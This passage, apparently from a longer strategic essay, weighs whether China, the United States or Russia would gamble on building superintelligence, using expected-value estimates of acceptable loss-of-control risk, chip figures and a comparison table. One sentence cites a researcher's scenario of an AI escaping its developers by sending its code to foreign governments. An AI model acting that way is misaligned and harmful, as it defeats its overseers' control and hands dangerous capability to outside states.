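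Other Chinese companies now talk in similar terms. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the laboratory Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take AGI seriously but don't yet expect AI far beyond human ability, though this could soon be out of date.

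A company's roadmap is weak evidence of the state's intentions. Wu was speaking at a conference for cloud customers, where executives have reason to make ambitious promises. Alibaba also has to earn money from ordinary customers, and a bid for superintelligence would divert chips from serving them. But companies are less independent of the state in China than in the United States. If Alibaba or Zhipu came close to an intelligence recursion, the Communist Party could quickly take over the project, and the state would then be making a bid it had never planned.

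On November 16, 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Three days later, Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterward that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting gives little more detail.

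The article in *Qiushi* bears on C and r more than on p. A leadership that believes the warning should demand much better odds before it gambles. However, the article does not call for slower development, and some readers take the article as the journal's own view. The absence of public racing doesn't rule out a secret program. The strongest reason to doubt that one exists is the chip shortage, because a serious program would take so many chips that Chinese companies would notice.

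### The United States as a state that could fall behind

The United States could be tempted into a desperate gamble even while its laboratories lead the world, because it could still lose ground if Chinese firms and armed forces made better use of slightly worse AI. It ranked only 21st in Microsoft's figures on AI adoption, and it installs about one new industrial robot for every nine in China.

The lead may not last. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1, and Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often helps competitors. They accept that a lead can survive for decades where it depends on factories and practical manufacturing knowledge, as it does for stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but China is strongest in manufacturing.

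*AI Race*, an older article by Prasad and Welch, explains why some Americans find the prospect of falling behind so alarming. Prasad and Welch point out that the Allies won the Second World War largely because they could outproduce the Axis, even though German and Japanese forces were better at first. They also fear that a temporary Chinese advantage in AI would tempt Xi to attack Taiwan before the advantage disappeared. Their wartime example is a good argument for factories and wide adoption but a weaker one for racing to superintelligence, because the Allies' advantage came from the size of their economies, not from a single invention.

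Unlike the other declining states considered so far, a declining United States would have good odds of winning. Suppose its chance is 70 percent. If its fallback is worth 0.7 and a failed bid 0.6, it should accept up to about a 9 percent risk of losing control when C is 2. If decline reduced those values to 0.5 and 0.4, the limit would rise to 15 percent. China's limit at the starting point in the earlier table was only 2 percent, because its bid would probably fail and leave it worse off than if it had not tried.

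The threat of sabotage would also deter the United States less if it were declining. Delaney's estimates implied a 42 percent chance of a damaging Chinese attack on an American project. Suppose such an attack would leave the United States where a failed bid would, and that the risk of losing control is 5 percent. With the stronger fallback, a bid would be worth about 0.70, no better than holding back. With the weaker fallback, a bid would be worth 0.58 and holding back 0.50.

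The United States can avoid that position more easily than most countries because it already has the models and the chips. Parrack calculates that even if Chinese AI were just as good, the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China in its economy and armed forces. Its diffusion problem lies in the firms, schools and agencies that don't use the AI available to them. Training and procurement would improve its fallback without adding to the risk of losing control, so a bid for superintelligence would be a needlessly dangerous way to solve the problem.

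### American intentions

American officials talk about racing much more openly than Chinese officials do. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give the project the military's highest priority for supplies. The report shows that the idea had respectable support in Washington, but not that the government adopted it, because the commission only advises Congress.

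The Trump administration's stated goal is "global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was discussing military systems far short of superintelligence, but his reasoning resembles what Hendrycks and colleagues feared from officials in an AI race.

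These statements also suggest that American leaders regard being first as normal. Prospect theory predicts the most reckless choices from that reference point. A government that aims to dominate would probably feel a modest decline more sharply than one that aims to catch up.

The word "superintelligence" in an official US document is now very weak evidence of a bid to build it. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), used the new term when it announced the November chip rule, which it said covered "super intelligence (SI) chips". A search of government documents for the term would therefore return many that have nothing to do with a bid.

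American policy has been less consistent than American rhetoric about the race. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. The November rule is evidence of more determination, but it slows China without speeding up American research.

Private companies make the American case harder to judge. Several openly pursue superintelligence, so the country could build it without any government official having weighed the risk. Some of their leaders have become more cautious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called in 2026 for slower development of frontier AI. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

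If American laboratories slowed down, China's odds might rise, as the trailing state's do in the race models. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often hears the argument that America can't slow down because China won't. Many of the people who make it admit they are not experts on China. Parrack's figures weaken that argument. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, American laboratories could cut their speed almost in half and still keep their lead. They would have to slow down further, or let China steal their work, before a Chinese bid became much more attractive. Theft is the more immediate problem, because Parrack doubts that the laboratories are on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

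### Russia's lack of means

Russia trails in frontier AI by far more than China does. None of its models was among the 200 that Microsoft used to compare countries in 2025. Western governments have barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia can't make comparable ones. The Russian company Yandex built the Chervonenkis supercomputer in 2021 with 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to about 500 H100s. Russian companies have probably acquired more chips since then, but even a hundred times as many as Chervonenkis has would provide less computing power than Horinger.

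A bid from this position would be irrational however bad the fallback was, provided that trying required any sacrifice. In the earlier example, the steeply declining state needed at least a 5 percent chance of winning for even a perfectly safe bid to make sense, and Russia's chance is surely far below that.

Russian President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In the same talk he called a monopoly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. The quotation is often used as evidence of ambition, but it could equally reflect a weaker state's fear of being ruled.

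Russia's fallback is better than its position at the AI frontier suggests. It has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, and it can download Chinese open-weight models that it could not have trained itself. The war in Ukraine has also forced its military to adopt AI quickly. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. A country far from the frontier can therefore still be ahead of richer rivals in one military use of AI.

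Russia's only obvious way to get close to superintelligence is theft, and it would still need chips to run what it stole. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI system trying to escape its developers might send its code to governments "who have little to lose and a lot to gain". Leaders who received the code could then face the choice of whether to gamble on superintelligence, even if their country had built nothing itself.

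Russia is more likely to gamble in ways other than building superintelligence. One is the preventive war that worries Hendrycks and Khoja. Another is automating nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states losing ground might hand these decisions to AI so that a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. Russian leaders could see such a step as defensive, but it could make accidental nuclear war more likely.

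### The three states compared

Exposure to sabotage depends on more than the size of each country's program. Cottier and Bye could tell from satellite images which buildings at Horinger, in China, were working by counting the cooling units and seeing vapor and moving fans. The site had taken about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March. American computing power is spread over more sites, but security at the laboratories is weak. Russia has little to sabotage.

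| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in diffusion | Strong in factories, with wide consumer use | 21st in adoption and behind China in factory automation | Ahead in some battlefield uses, weak elsewhere |
| Position at the frontier | Six to nine months behind, with a seventh to a ninth of American computing power | Leads | Far behind |
| Trend | Wider compute gap likely in 2027, then dependent on its chip factories | Keeps its lead in chips, while rivals quickly copy its models | Increasingly dependent on Chinese models |
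| Odds if it bids | Low, unless American laboratories slow sharply or lose their secrets | Good | Negligible |
| Fallback | Fairly good | Very good, and easy to improve | Poor economically, but protected by nuclear weapons |
| Exposure to sabotage | High, because its best chips are few and its large sites are visible | Moderate, mainly through cyberattack and theft | Low, because there is no large program to attack |
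| Present judgment | A bid is a mistake, and there is little sign of one | The most capable of a bid and the least in need of one | A bid is a mistake, and other gambles are more likely |
| Evidence that would change it | The state pools companies' chips, laboratories stop publishing models, or the chip program fails under strict controls | Congress funds a crash program, or adoption stalls while Chinese forces pull ahead | A large hidden cluster of chips, or stolen frontier models with the hardware to run them |
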